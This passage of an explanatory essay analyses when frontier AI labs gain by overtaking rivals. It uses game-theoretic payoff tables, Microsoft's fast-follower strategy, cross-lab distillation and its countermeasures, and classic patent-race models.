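# Why frontier AI labs may hold back from overtaking one another when training is very expensive

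## What overtaking a rival means and when it pays

Frontier AI labs are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write, program, analyse documents and carry out long tasks on a computer. The frontier is the highest level of general capability that any developer has reached. Advancing it is very expensive, and the cost has tended to grow with each generation of models. Still, rivals often catch up within months, and often for less money, because by then they know much of what the leader had to find out.

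This raises the question of whether a lab should want to be first at all. Some people think a company does better as a fast follower, staying a few months behind to save money, which is how Microsoft described its strategy in 2025. Some expect leaders to build stronger models and keep them in reserve. Others argue that a lab worried about safety should match the best models but never go beyond them. Critics reply that competition makes all of these strategies unworkable. Much of this disagreement depends on how much a lead costs, how long it lasts and how much it earns.

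### The labs and their costs

As of December 2026, the leading labs are Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). Their order changes fast. On 27 October, Claude Opus 5.5 led the testing company Artificial Analysis's index with 58 points, one ahead of GPT-6 Astra, while Google's best model had 50 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Three weeks later, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon all ranked above Opus 5.5 (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026).

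Other measures rank different models first. On Arena, a website where people vote on answers without knowing which model wrote them, Gemini models took the top three places in late November and Fable 5.2 came seventh, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026). In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested models on high-value work such as chip design and quantitative trading, and GPT-6.2 Astra came first. "Overtaking" here therefore means making a leap, a costly step that puts one lab's model far enough ahead of its rivals' models for customers to notice. A lead of a point or two on one index is not enough.

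Several companies are close behind the leaders. Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI both narrowed the gap in 2026, though an investor quoted in Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) did not think they had caught OpenAI or Anthropic. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, by the industry research group Epoch AI, estimates that SpaceXAI probably had the fifth-most computing power of any AI lab in late 2025. Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best models anyone can download trail by about three months. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in a 2025 interview on the podcast Cheeky Pint that three to six companies could build frontier models and cover their own costs.

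These companies' main expense is training. A training run is the long computation that produces a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two stages. In pre-training, developers feed the model huge amounts of text, images and other data, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model, partly by rewarding good answers. It takes less computing but a lot of human labour.

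The final training run, which produces the version a lab releases, is only part of what a model costs. The lab first pays for trial runs to find out which ideas work (Epoch AI notes that labs often call them "derisking runs"), artificially generated training data, and whole models it never releases. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that this preparatory work cost more than the final runs at the three companies it could assess. After release, the lab also pays for the computing power used to answer customers. That cost grows with sales, but the lab owes the money for the preparatory work and the final run whether or not anyone buys.

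So a lab spends most of the money before any comes in. Amodei gave a simplified example on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026. A lab trains a model for $1 billion in one year. The next year the model brings in $4 billion and costs $1 billion to serve, which leaves $2 billion of profit over its life. But in that same year the lab spends $10 billion training the successor, so it reports a heavy loss even though each model is profitable.

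Amodei explained that labs have to reserve data centres a year or two before they need them, based on a guess about demand, and that a lab that buys enough for tenfold growth but gets fivefold can go bankrupt. A lab must then divide its chips between training and serving customers. Chips used to train a new model can't earn money from customers at the same time, and that lost income is also part of the cost of overtaking a rival.

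### Developing, using and releasing a model

To overtake a rival, a lab makes three decisions: whether to develop a stronger model, whether to use it inside the company (for instance, to write code or run research), and whether to release it to outsiders through a paid service or as a download. It can take one of these steps without taking the next.

Researchers don't quite agree on what counts as internal deployment. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) defines it as making a system available exclusively within the organisation that built it, and distinguishes this from development, when the system exists but nobody is using it yet. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) objects to the word "exclusively". It defines internal deployment by whether the model does privileged work, such as AI research or maintaining the lab's own infrastructure,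 which a model can do while the public also uses it. The broader definition works better for questions about competition, because a model that speeds up a lab's research does so whether or not customers also have access to it.

Some gap between finishing a model and releasing it is normal. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) reports that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it to the public. OpenAI and Anthropic also seem to have used several later models internally first. A held-back model is one that a lab keeps internal, delays or offers only to selected users. Because of these models, the public frontier, which counts only released models, can be some way behind the true one. Raschka gives this caveat about his own figures.

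The three decisions also have very different consequences. Developing the model accounts for nearly all of a lab's upfront spending. Releasing it brings in the revenue but also lets competitors study the model and train their own on its outputs, a technique called distillation. Distillation can't move the frontier by itself, since it needs a stronger model to copy from, but it helps others catch up. Using the model internally brings in no revenue and gives competitors less to learn from.

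### A two-lab example

Suppose two labs, X and Y, have equally good models. Each must choose whether to leap (which here means developing a stronger model and releasing it) or to stay put, and neither knows what the other will do. Five quantities settle the matter:

- C is the cost of the leap.
- c is the fraction of C that a follower later pays to reach the same level.
- L is the lead time, the number of months before the follower draws level.
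- G is the extra profit per month from being ahead, compared with being level.
- B is the profit lost per month from being behind, compared with being level.

The fraction c is below 1 because knowledge from one lab's work lowers a rival's cost, an effect called spillover. Denain and Wu list some ways this happens: ideas spread through publications and rumours, competitors train on a frontier model's outputs or work backwards from its behaviour, and sometimes just learning that something can be done is enough to lower the cost.

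G is the extra profit a lab earns by overtaking its rivals. It is much smaller than the model's total profit, because a lab whose model is only as good as its rivals' models still has customers. Amodei's $1 billion model may be a good investment and still have earned most of its money while level with the competition, so evidence that models earn back their cost does not show that overtaking rivals is profitable.

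These payoffs are measured against the case where both labs stay put, which counts as zero. A lab that leaps alone earns G a month for L months and pays C, so it ends with G × L − C. The lab it leaves behind loses B a month for L months and then pays c × C to catch up, so it ends with −(B × L) − (c × C). If both leap, each pays C and neither gets ahead, so each ends with −C.

Two conditions follow. If the rival stays put, leaping pays when

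G × L > C.

Call this the overtaking condition. If the rival leaps, the choice is between losing C by leaping too and losing B × L + c × C by waiting. Leaping too is the cheaper of these when

B × L > (1 − c) × C.

Call this the keeping-up condition. Its right-hand side is the discount that a patient lab gets for letting somebody else go first.

In this example, a leap costs $5 billion, a follower pays 40 per cent of that, and G and B are both $1.5 billion a month. These numbers are fictional and are used to show how the answer changes. Each cell in the tables below gives X's result and then Y's, in billions of dollars.

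With a lead time of four months:

| | Y stays put | Y leaps |
|---|---|---|
| X stays put | 0, 0 | −8, +1 |
| X leaps | +1, −8 | −5, −5 |

Leading for four months earns $6 billion, more than the $5 billion cost, so the overtaking condition holds. Trailing for four months loses $6 billion, more than the $3 billion discount for waiting, so the keeping-up condition holds too. Each lab does better by leaping, whatever the other does, so both leap and each ends up $5 billion worse off than if neither had.

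This is a prisoner's dilemma, named after the story of two prisoners who each confess, although both would get lighter sentences if both stayed silent. Cheaper imitation would not get the labs out of the dilemma here. Even if the follower could catch up for free, waiting would save it $5 billion, less than the $6 billion it loses by trailing.

With a lead time of three months and everything else the same:

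| | Y stays put | Y leaps |
|---|---|---|
| X stays put | 0, 0 | −6.5, −0.5 |
| X leaps | −0.5, −6.5 | −5, −5 |

Leading now earns only $4.5 billion, so a lab that leaps alone loses money. But trailing also loses a lab $4.5 billion, which is more than it saves by waiting, so each lab leaps only if it expects the other to. Two outcomes are stable, both labs staying put and both leaping, meaning that neither lab gains by changing its choice alone. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together but are each tempted to settle for a hare.

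But two labs that would both rather stay put can easily end up racing because each suspects the other will leap. Leaping saves a lab $1.5 billion if its rival also leaps and wastes only $0.5 billion if the rival stays put, so a lab should leap as soon as it thinks the chance of a rival leap is above one in four.

With a lead time of six weeks, or 1.5 months:

| | Y stays put | Y leaps |
|---|---|---|
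| X stays put | 0, 0 | −4.25, −2.75 |
| X leaps | −2.75, −4.25 | −5, −5 |

A six-week lead earns $2.25 billion, far less than it costs to gain, and a lab that falls six weeks behind loses less than it saves by waiting. So neither lab leaps, even if it is certain that the other is about to. On these numbers, the keeping-up condition starts to hold at a lead time of two months, and the overtaking condition at about three months and ten days.

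The last case goes back to four months but cuts the loss from being behind to $0.5 billion a month. That might describe a market where a better model attracts new customers and takes few from the older one.

| | Y stays put | Y leaps |
|---|---|---|
| X stays put | 0, 0 | −4, +1 |
| X leaps | +1, −4 | −5, −5 |

Now each lab wants to leap if its rival stays put and wait if its rival leaps, so one leads and the other follows. This is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. The table doesn't determine which lab leads, and each has a reason to convince the other that it will leap no matter what.

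People often describe the real situation with the first of these tables in mind. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* puts the label in its headline, and *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of test scenarios for AI models, files capability races under prisoner's dilemma while reserving Chicken for brinkmanship and the stag hunt for the adoption of safe practices. But the same race between the same two labs can be any of these games, or no dilemma at all, depending on a few weeks of lead time or on how many customers walk away. Whoever says the labs are in a prisoner's dilemma is making a claim about L, G, B and C. (Axios also has a different loss in mind, the danger from moving too fast. The labs in the example lose only money.)

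Expensive training discourages leaps only when its cost grows faster than the gain from a month of leading or the loss from a month of trailing. If C rises to $12 billion and nothing else changes, even a four-month lead isn't worth seizing or matching. But the stakes may well rise with the cost. Amodei suggested on Cheeky Pint that when a lab spends ten times as much on a model, a pharmaceutical company will often value the result at about ten times as much. If C, G and B all grow tenfold, both conditions come out as they did before.

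### What the example leaves out

The industry has more than the two labs in the example. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) extends a two-company race game to any number of companies. In the three-month case above, extra rivals make restraint harder. Suppose a lab has four competitors, each with a one-in-ten chance of leaping, and that trailing one of them is as bad as trailing all of them. The chance that at least one leaps is about 34 per cent, which is above the one-in-four threshold even though each competitor's own chance is below it.

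It also assumes that everyone knows the numbers, but a training run may disappoint, and nobody can say beforehand how long a lead will last. A lab with plenty of money might decide based on average outcomes, but one that has borrowed against next year's revenue can't, because a single bad guess could put it out of business.

This argument also assumes that the market doesn't grow. If better models bring in new business for every lab that has one, leaping becomes more attractive, but the keeping-up condition barely changes, because a follower also gets the growth once it has drawn level. With enough growth, both labs would gain if both leapt, and neither would regret it. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses payoffs of this kind. In each round, two companies earn 2 apiece if both cut corners on safety and 1 apiece if both take care, which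 game theorists call a Deadlock. It becomes a dilemma only over the whole race, once a company's maximum risk of losing its winnings exceeds about 13 per cent.

Real labs also compete repeatedly. A lab that stays put in one round may advance in a later one, and a lab that has fallen behind may skip a level and pass the leader instead of drawing even. Repeated competition also adds to the pressure to keep training. Dwarkesh Patel, interviewing Amodei on the Dwarkesh Podcast, remarked that a lab that stopped training new models would make a profit for two months and then lose its margins.

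The example also treats developing and releasing a model as one decision. In the three-month case, a lab that leaps alone loses $0.5 billion, so it should not build the model. But if it has already built the model, the $5 billion is spent either way, and releasing the model would bring in $4.5 billion. Releasing a model can therefore make sense even when the lead is too short to justify training it, so a lab that holds back a finished model needs some reason other than the cost of training.

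Finally, the example includes no danger. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) adds it to a similar race, whose prize is artificial general intelligence. The first lab to deploy it pays a sunk cost I, much like C. With probability π, the system does what its makers intend, and the lab keeps a fraction 1 − S of the value V, with the rest going to the follower. Otherwise there is a catastrophe, and the lab loses D. The lab's expected payoff is therefore (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I. Because the catastrophe is global, a lab that holds back saves I but is still harmed if its rival deploys and the system fails.

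## The view that following is cheaper than leading

The best-known defence of following comes from Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division. In April 2025, Microsoft owned many AI chips but wasn't using them to build the most capable models. Suleyman told CNBC this was because a company pays less if it waits three or six months "for the frontier to go first" (CNBC report carried by NBC San Diego, *Microsoft AI chief Suleyman sees advantage in building models*). He called this "off-frontier" and said the strategy was to "play a very tight second".

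His main reason was the expense of being first. It would also have duplicated the work of OpenAI, in which Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion and which was already building frontier models that Microsoft could use. A company that waits can also concentrate on the uses its customers care about.

Suleyman's follower can still sell frontier models because it gets them from another company. Microsoft put OpenAI's models into Copilot, its AI assistant, so when OpenAI leapt ahead, Copilot improved too. In the two-lab example's terms, B (the profit lost per month from being behind) was small for Microsoft. The plan depends on a small B because a leap in that example costs $5 billion, so a follower can't save more than that by waiting, even if it then catches up for free. If it trails for six months, waiting pays only when B is below about $830 million a month. At the example's $1.5 billion a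 month, it would lose $9 billion in profit to save at most $5 billion.

### What Microsoft did next

Microsoft followed partly out of obligation. According to Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025), its agreement with OpenAI had barred it from pursuing artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that equals or surpasses people across a broad range of fields. By November 2025 Microsoft was free to do so, and Suleyman launched a team to build its own "superintelligence". He told Fortune (2025) that he wanted the team to develop "the absolute frontier", while Microsoft kept its early access to OpenAI's best models.

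In one week of April 2026, Suleyman argued for both leading and following. "We must deliver the absolute frontier," he said in Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Aims to Create Large Cutting-Edge AI Models By 2027* (2026). He also told a journalist that there was "an enormous advantage in being just behind the frontier", because Microsoft could use previews of the best models in its products and in its own research. Albergotti (2026), in *Microsoft doesn’t mind following the leader on AI*, saw "a generous serving of cope" in this and thought Suleyman would surely rather lead. That seems right, but the two statements are compatible if following is a temporary stage that lets a company stay in business cheaply while it builds up its staff and computing power.

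Soon afterward, in June, *Building a hill-climbing machine* (Suleyman, 2026) announced seven in-house models, including MAI-Thinking-1, a medium-sized model that people preferred to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Microsoft's blind comparisons. Suleyman told Semafor that Microsoft was now "neck and neck" with the state of the art of a few months earlier. The off-frontier plan would have put Microsoft in roughly the same position, but he was now promising that it would catch up. In August Ali Farhadi, who leads the superintelligence team, told Foley (2026), in *Microsoft 2.5*, that self-sufficiency was a long-term mission.

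Within a year Microsoft had stopped treating second place as the goal, but it kept promoting the low prices that second place is supposed to allow. Suleyman (2026), in *Optimizing the frontier performance curve*, advised companies to choose how much performance they want for their money. Kobsik (2026) pointed out in *Microsoft AI bets on cheap specialist models instead of chasing the frontier* that Microsoft's leading cybersecurity system still passed hard tasks to OpenAI's models. In November, Microsoft AI (2026), in *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance*, advertised a programming model with 98 per cent of the quality of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol at about 40 per cent of the price.

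### Why a follower pays less

A lab trying to match a model that a rival has released knows that such a model is possible. If a leader tries methods that each have a one-in-three chance of working, at $1 billion a try, it will spend $3 billion on average to find one that works. A follower that learns which method worked spends $1 billion. A follower that learns only that some method worked still has to search, but it can be more confident that there is something to find.

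Failed experiments account for much of the cost of developing a model. Denain and Wu estimate that preparatory work costs more than the final training runs. If so, a follower that could skip all of that work would pay less than half of what the leader paid. But no follower can skip all of it. Microsoft's account of its June models describes constant testing, including removing parts of a system one at a time to see which matter.

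Some of what the leader learned is never published, but a follower can hire the people who know it. Suleyman co-founded DeepMind, then ran the start-up Inflection, and in 2024 brought colleagues from Inflection to Microsoft. Moving between labs is easy in California, where courts generally won't enforce contracts that forbid employees to join a competitor.

A lab also saves money by waiting, because chips get cheaper and training methods get more efficient. If the computing needed to reach a fixed level of capability falls fourfold a year, a lab that waits six months needs half as much, and one that waits three months needs about 30 per cent less. Unlike the other savings, this one doesn't require a leader. A lab gets part of it even if all its rivals wait too, although somebody still has to do the research that improves the methods.

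A follower can also use the leader's released models to write code or check results. Suleyman named this as one benefit of Microsoft's access to previews. The most direct use is distillation, which Microsoft says it refuses to do.

The most striking figure for these savings comes from Microsoft, which in October 2026 announced MAI-Base-2, a model it had pre-trained on about 16,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips over 38 days. *Microsoft's AI Chief Says It Built a Better Model Than OpenAI's* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that Suleyman told staff the model beat the base model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 with a quarter of the computing. If the claim is accurate, c, the fraction of the leader's cost that a follower pays, would be 0.25 for this stage of training, compared with 0.4 in the two-lab example.

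Microsoft's claim that MAI-Base-2 outperformed a comparable OpenAI model with a quarter of the compute calls for some caution. Microsoft published no benchmark results with the announcement, and the model had not yet been through post-training. The comparison came from private tests of how well each model predicts data. 凤凰网's *微软AI负责人：自研模型MAI-Base-2性能超OpenAI同类，算力仅其四分之一* (2026) reported that those tests drew on technical information that Microsoft has about OpenAI's models. Few other followers have comparable information. The compute figure also leaves out salaries and experiments at both companies. OpenAI had also moved on to GPT-6 Astra, which ranked second on Artificial Analysis's index before the end of the month.

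Even if the 0.25 figure is correct, it would not make labs much more patient. In the two-lab example, it raises the amount saved by waiting from $3 billion to $3.75 billion. With B at $1.5 billion a month, waiting is then worthwhile for lead times of up to two and a half months instead of two. Cheaper imitation helps a follower that loses little by trailing, but it can't make up for the loss if customers leave.

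### Distillation as a way to catch up

Labs routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is over companies that distil a competitor's model without permission. OpenAI began raising this privately soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. In February 2026, OpenAI sent a memo to a committee of the US House of Representatives accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American labs' work, according to the Taipei Times (2026). Google, Anthropic and xAI have made similar accusations against Chinese companies, according to Mahmood's written testimony to the same committee in April.

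The most detailed numbers come from Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which attributes more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese labs. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of them, Moonshot for 3.4 million, and DeepSeek, which gets most of the public blame, for only about 150,000. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. So a follower can start learning from a leader's new model within a day of its release.

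By September Anthropic had named seven labs and attributed a single operation of 151 million exchanges to Alibaba, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). That is more than nine times the February total for all three labs, though the increase may partly reflect better detection.

The number of exchanges doesn't show how much money the copying saved. A joint advisory on Chinese distillation from three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), reports much shorter development times and lower training costs, and calls distillation the core of the Chinese companies' AI strategy. In a White House memo, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, was more careful about the quality of the results. According to ASIS International, he warned of products that appear to match American models on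 select benchmarks at a fraction of the cost. A model trained to imitate another's answers can do well on familiar tests but fall short on unfamiliar work.

All these accusers have a stake. Anthropic, for example, supports restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, and it argues that Chinese labs' progress depends in significant part on copying, which would explain why they have kept up despite the restrictions. Their stakes are a reason to be careful about how much of the catching up distillation explains, but a much weaker reason to doubt that large-scale distillation happens, since several companies and the US government report it.

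Labs have responded by making their models harder to learn from. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China. It uses automated systems to look for signs of distillation, shares what it finds with other labs and cloud providers, and has tightened its checks on the kinds of accounts that distillers used most. It has also restricted access to Claude's reasoning, the step-by-step working it produces before answering, which is especially useful as training material. OpenAI has hidden its models' raw reasoning from users since it introduced o1 in 2024, citing competitive advantage as one reason.

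These measures seem to have had a large effect. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites early evidence that the new methods cut the data distillers collect by around 90 to 99 per cent. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) gives the same range, as a 10- to 100-fold drop, for text from Claude's reasoning. Anthropic announced this only in October 2026, so nobody yet knows whether the drop will last or how much it will slow the labs that rely on distillation.

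### Three economic models of waiting

Economists studied the choice between leading and following long before AI labs existed. Kenneth Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) compares what an invention is worth to a monopolist and to a firm in a competitive market. Arrow assumed that nobody else could enter the monopolist's market and that an inventor could collect the full profit from an invention without being copied. Under those assumptions, the monopolist gains less because some of the new product's earnings replace what the old product already earned. Economists now call this the replacement effect.

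Suppose a lab makes $2 billion a month from its current model and could make $3 billion from a better one that costs $5 billion to develop. The better model would add only $1 billion a month, so the lab would need five months to recover the cost. A newcomer that could capture the same market with the same model would gain the full $3 billion a month and recover the cost in under two months.

This gives a comfortable leader a reason to slow down, but it doesn't explain why a follower would stay behind, and a follower with little revenue has a strong reason to overtake. The leader can also stay comfortable only if it is safe from competition. AI labs are not, because their ranking changes quickly, and a rival will soon replace the product of any lab that declines to do so itself.

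The replacement effect fits Microsoft better than it fits the leading labs. Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its cloud business and holds a stake in OpenAI that Ehsan puts at $135 billion, so a Microsoft model that took OpenAI's customers would cost Microsoft some of its own money. But when Microsoft's own model answers a question in Copilot, Microsoft keeps the margin it would otherwise pay a partner, which gives it a reason to build its own models.

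Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro's *R&D Rivalry with Licensing or Imitation* (1987) models a race that allows for copying. Two firms can each develop the same innovation, at a cost that falls over time, and both know what everyone stands to earn. The race ends when one firm develops the innovation, and the other may then be able to license or imitate it. A firm's stand-alone incentive is how much better off it would be with the innovation than it is now. Its pre-emption incentive is how much better off it would be developing the innovation itself than letting its rival develop it first. In the two-lab example, these incentives are G and G + B, respectively, for each month of the lead.

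Two firms will both hurry to innovate when copying is hard, because the one that loses the race ends up worse off than before. If copying is easy, the loser may end up better off than before. Suppose each firm is worth $10 billion, and an innovation that costs $4 billion would make its developer worth $15 billion before subtracting that cost and its imitator worth $13 billion. The developer would gain by ending up with $11 billion, but the imitator would gain more, so each firm has a reason to wait for the other to pay for the innovation. Once the cost drops below $2 billion, leading is better again because the developer ends up with more than $13 billion.

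This is the best theoretical support for Suleyman's plan, and Microsoft's position in 2025 comes close to the case it describes, since Microsoft could sell OpenAI's innovations almost as soon as OpenAI made them. It fits OpenAI and Anthropic much less well. They compete for many of the same customers, and neither has the right to sell the other's models, so a leap by one probably hurts the other. Katz and Shapiro also consider only a single innovation, whereas AI labs start on the next model straight away, and a customer who leaves during one round may not be back for the next.

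Helen Weeds added uncertainty in *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (2002). Each of two firms can spend a fixed sum, K, on research, and can't get it back. Success then arrives at a random time, the first firm to succeed wins a patent and with it the whole prize, and the value of the prize rises and falls unpredictably. A firm that waits can see whether the prize is becoming more valuable before it spends anything. So even a firm with no rival shouldn't invest the moment a project is worth slightly more than it costs. It should wait until

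V > β/(β − 1) × K,

where V is the expected value of the project and β is a number above 1 that gets smaller as the value of the prize gets more volatile. With a discount rate of 10 per cent, no upward trend and a volatility of about 32 per cent a year, β is 2. A lab should then put $5 billion into a project only if it expects the project to be worth at least $10 billion.

In one of Weeds's two outcomes, a rival reduces this patience, as one firm invests early to get ahead and the other follows later. In the other outcome, both firms wait even longer than a firm with no rival would. Each knows that if it starts, the other will start too, and both will then be paying for a race that only one can win, so both hold back without any agreement between them. Such waiting is more likely when success would take a long time and the value of the prize is very uncertain. When success comes quickly,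 a firm that starts first may win before the other can react.

Parts of Weeds's model describe AI labs well, since they have to commit money to data centres early and can't easily recover it. But no patent awards the whole market to the first lab, and a second lab with an equally good model still gets customers, so being late does less harm than in the model. The speed of training is a bigger obstacle to waiting. Microsoft pre-trained MAI-Base-2 in 38 days, and short runs favour the outcome in which one lab moves early. Waiting also requires each lab to notice when the other has started, which is hard because outsiders can see a data centre being built but can't easily tell what is running inside it.

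### Depending on somebody else to lead

Suleyman was describing a good position for Microsoft, given that OpenAI was going to lead anyway. If every lab took his advice, nobody would build the models they all intended to copy until better chips had lowered the cost of a leap enough for one lab to make money by going first. Widespread following would therefore slow progress at the frontier, perhaps by a lot, but wouldn't stop it.

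A follower's dependence on its leader is more serious, because the leader can change the terms. Microsoft added OpenAI to its list of competitors in 2024, and OpenAI turned to Oracle for some of its computing power. In the same CNBC interview in which he praised coming second, Suleyman called it "absolutely mission-critical" for Microsoft to be able to do without partners in the long term, so even the strategy's best-known advocate didn't mean to rely on it forever. Preparing to lead also uses up some of the money saved by following, because the company has to pay for researchers and chips that a pure follower could do without.

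Followers without a contract are in a weaker position because the leader is trying to stop them from learning from it. If the leader keeps its best model internal, they cannot distil it. They could still hire the leader's former employees and would often hear roughly what it had achieved, but catching up would cost more and take longer.

Defences that make following slower and more expensive might not reduce the number of labs at the frontier. Suppose a leap costs the leader $5 billion, and a follower loses $1.5 billion (B) for each month it trails. If the follower can match the leap two months later for 25 per cent of the leader's cost, it saves $3.75 billion and loses $3 billion, so it does better to wait. If better defences raise its share of the cost to 60 per cent and the delay to four months, it saves only $2 billion and loses $6 billion. It then does better to make the leap itself,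 if it has the money and the chips.

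## The view that leaders can deter rivals and keep their best models back

A lab with enough money to overtake the leaders may still decide not to try if it expects them to respond at once. Gwern Branwen, who writes about AI, described such a case in March 2024. In his scenario, two labs, one of them Anthropic, share the top of the market. A challenger could spend $10 billion on a model better than theirs, but the leaders would then cut their prices or release an even better model that they had been holding back. The challenger would end up third, with a model nobody had much reason to buy, and go bankrupt.

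Gwern presented the two-lab market as a possibility and compared it with Intel and AMD in processors and Illumina in gene sequencing. In his account, those companies enjoyed large margins because attacking them was dangerous, since they had saved up improvements that they could release against anyone who became a threat. An improvement held back for this purpose is a competitive reserve. If he is right, a lab can be too far ahead to catch without ever selling its best model.

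### What the threat requires

The scenario works only if each of these steps does:

1. Both leaders earn enough from the models they already sell to train better ones. They can't do that if they compete away their profits against each other.
2. At least one of them finishes a better model and holds it back. The model has to beat whatever a challenger could build, and it has to be ready to launch, with the safety testing done and enough chips to serve customers.
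3. The challenger knows, or at least suspects, that the reserve exists.
4. The challenger believes that the leaders would really respond.
5. The challenger therefore keeps its money, and the leaders go on selling their older models at a good margin.

Cutting prices is a less believable response than releasing a finished model. A leader with sales of $4 billion a month that cuts its prices by a quarter gives up $1 billion a month from customers it already had. The challenger will already have spent its $10 billion, so it will keep selling at any price that covers the cost of running its model, and the price war could last a long time. Releasing a finished model costs the leader much less, because it has already paid for the training, and the release would help it keep its customers.

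But if releasing the reserve is so cheap, each leader might be tempted to use it against the other. Each holds off because the other would respond by releasing its own reserve, which would leave the two level again with nothing in reserve to deter a challenger. So the arrangement is stable only if both leaders have reserves and each knows that the other does.

### A challenger's calculation

Suppose overtaking the leaders costs the challenger $10 billion, and it would earn $2.5 billion a month more with the best model on the market than it earns in third place. If the leaders have no stronger model in reserve and need six months to respond, the challenger earns an extra $15 billion, for a net gain of $5 billion. If a leader has a stronger model ready and releases it within a week, the challenger earns only about $0.6 billion extra and loses $9.4 billion.

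Usually the challenger won't know which of these situations it is in. If p is the probability that a leader has such a reserve, the challenger's expected lead time in months is

6 × (1 − p) + 0.25 × p.

It needs a four-month lead to recover its $10 billion, so the leap stops being worthwhile when p is above about 35 per cent.

| Chance of a reserve | Expected lead time | Expected extra profit | Result after paying for the leap |
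|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6 months | $15.0 billion | +$5.0 billion |
| 35% | 4 months | $10.0 billion | about 0 |
| 70% | 2 months | $4.9 billion | −$5.1 billion |
| 100% | 1 week | $0.6 billion | −$9.4 billion |

On these numbers, the leaders can deter a challenger that thinks there is more than about a one-in-three chance they have a reserve.

The calculation assumes that the challenger falls back to third place. If the leader's reserve only matched the challenger's model, the two would be level, which might earn the challenger $1.5 billion a month more than being third. The challenger would then recover the rest of its money in a little over six months, despite having led for only a week. A reserve that only matches the challenger's model is therefore a weak deterrent, unless the market is too small for another lab.

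So far, the richest challengers have not given up. Meta and SpaceXAI both narrowed the gap in 2026, and Microsoft started its own frontier effort in late 2025. A $9.4 billion loss would put most start-ups out of business, but these companies could survive it and try again. Other parties have reasons to support a challenger. Nvidia would rather sell chips to many labs than to two, some governments don't want to depend on a foreign company's model, and large customers get better prices when they have another supplier.

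### When a small lead is enough

Economists worked out much of the theory in the 1980s by studying patent races. In 1983, Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues asked in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* how far ahead a firm has to be before its rival gives up. In their simplest case, two firms do research at a fixed pace, and each becomes more likely to make the discovery as it gains experience. A firm working alone would expect a profit, but if both kept going until one succeeded, both would expect a loss. The firm that starts second therefore drops out immediately, even if it is only a moment behind.

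The reasoning works backwards from a later point in the race. The leader will be the first to gain enough experience to profit from continuing even against a competitor. After that it will never quit, so the follower, which would still expect a loss, would have to. The follower foresees this and quits at the start to save its money, even though it might have won with a little luck.

This result holds only if the market can't support both firms. That may not be true of AI, where Amodei guessed that three to six companies could build frontier models and cover their costs. The follower must also have no chance of passing the leader. Fudenberg and colleagues showed that when research has stages, a follower may stay in because it might make a preliminary breakthrough first and take the lead, and the old leader may then quit.

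Their last case involves no chance, but each firm sees what the other has done only after a delay. In each period a firm can stand still, take one step, or take two steps at more than twice the cost of one. If the firms are level and not too far from the end, both take two steps per period. A firm that is two or more steps behind drops out, and the leader continues at the cheaper pace of one step per period. If the gap is one step, the outcome is uncertain.

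Suppose the prize is worth $20 billion, one step costs $1 billion and two steps cost $4 billion. The leader needs one more step and the follower needs two. If the leader always took one step, the follower could take two and tie, which would give it an even chance of the prize. If the leader always took two, the follower would quit, and the leader would have wasted $3 billion. So both firms have to be unpredictable. The leader takes one step 40 per cent of the time, and the follower quits 70 per cent of the time. When the follower takes two steps, its expected winnings are 0.4 × $10 billion = $4 billion, which equals the cost of those steps.

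In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, Harris and Vickers (1985) model two firms that take turns spending money to move towards a finishing line. Who wins depends on each firm's distance from the line, how much it values the prize, how patient it is and how efficiently it turns money into progress. The winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival, because the other firm can see that the winner would outdo any effort it could afford. A leading AI lab may have this kind of advantage over a newcomer, since it already has customers to whom it can sell a better model.

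Vickers (1985), in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, describes a variation that comes closer to a competitive reserve. An established firm only wants to stop a newcomer from getting a patent, so it doesn't have to finish the invention itself. Once it is close enough to beat any attempt the newcomer might make, the newcomer stays out, and both can stop spending. An AI lab couldn't stop spending at that point, because the frontier keeps moving, unlike the fixed finishing line in Vickers's race.

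When progress depends partly on luck, followers slow down but don't necessarily quit. Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, found that the leader works harder than the follower and that both work harder as the gap closes. Grossman and Shapiro (1987), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, found the same pattern in a two-stage race. Vickers's thesis has some numbers for a similar race, with effort measured in proportion to the prize:

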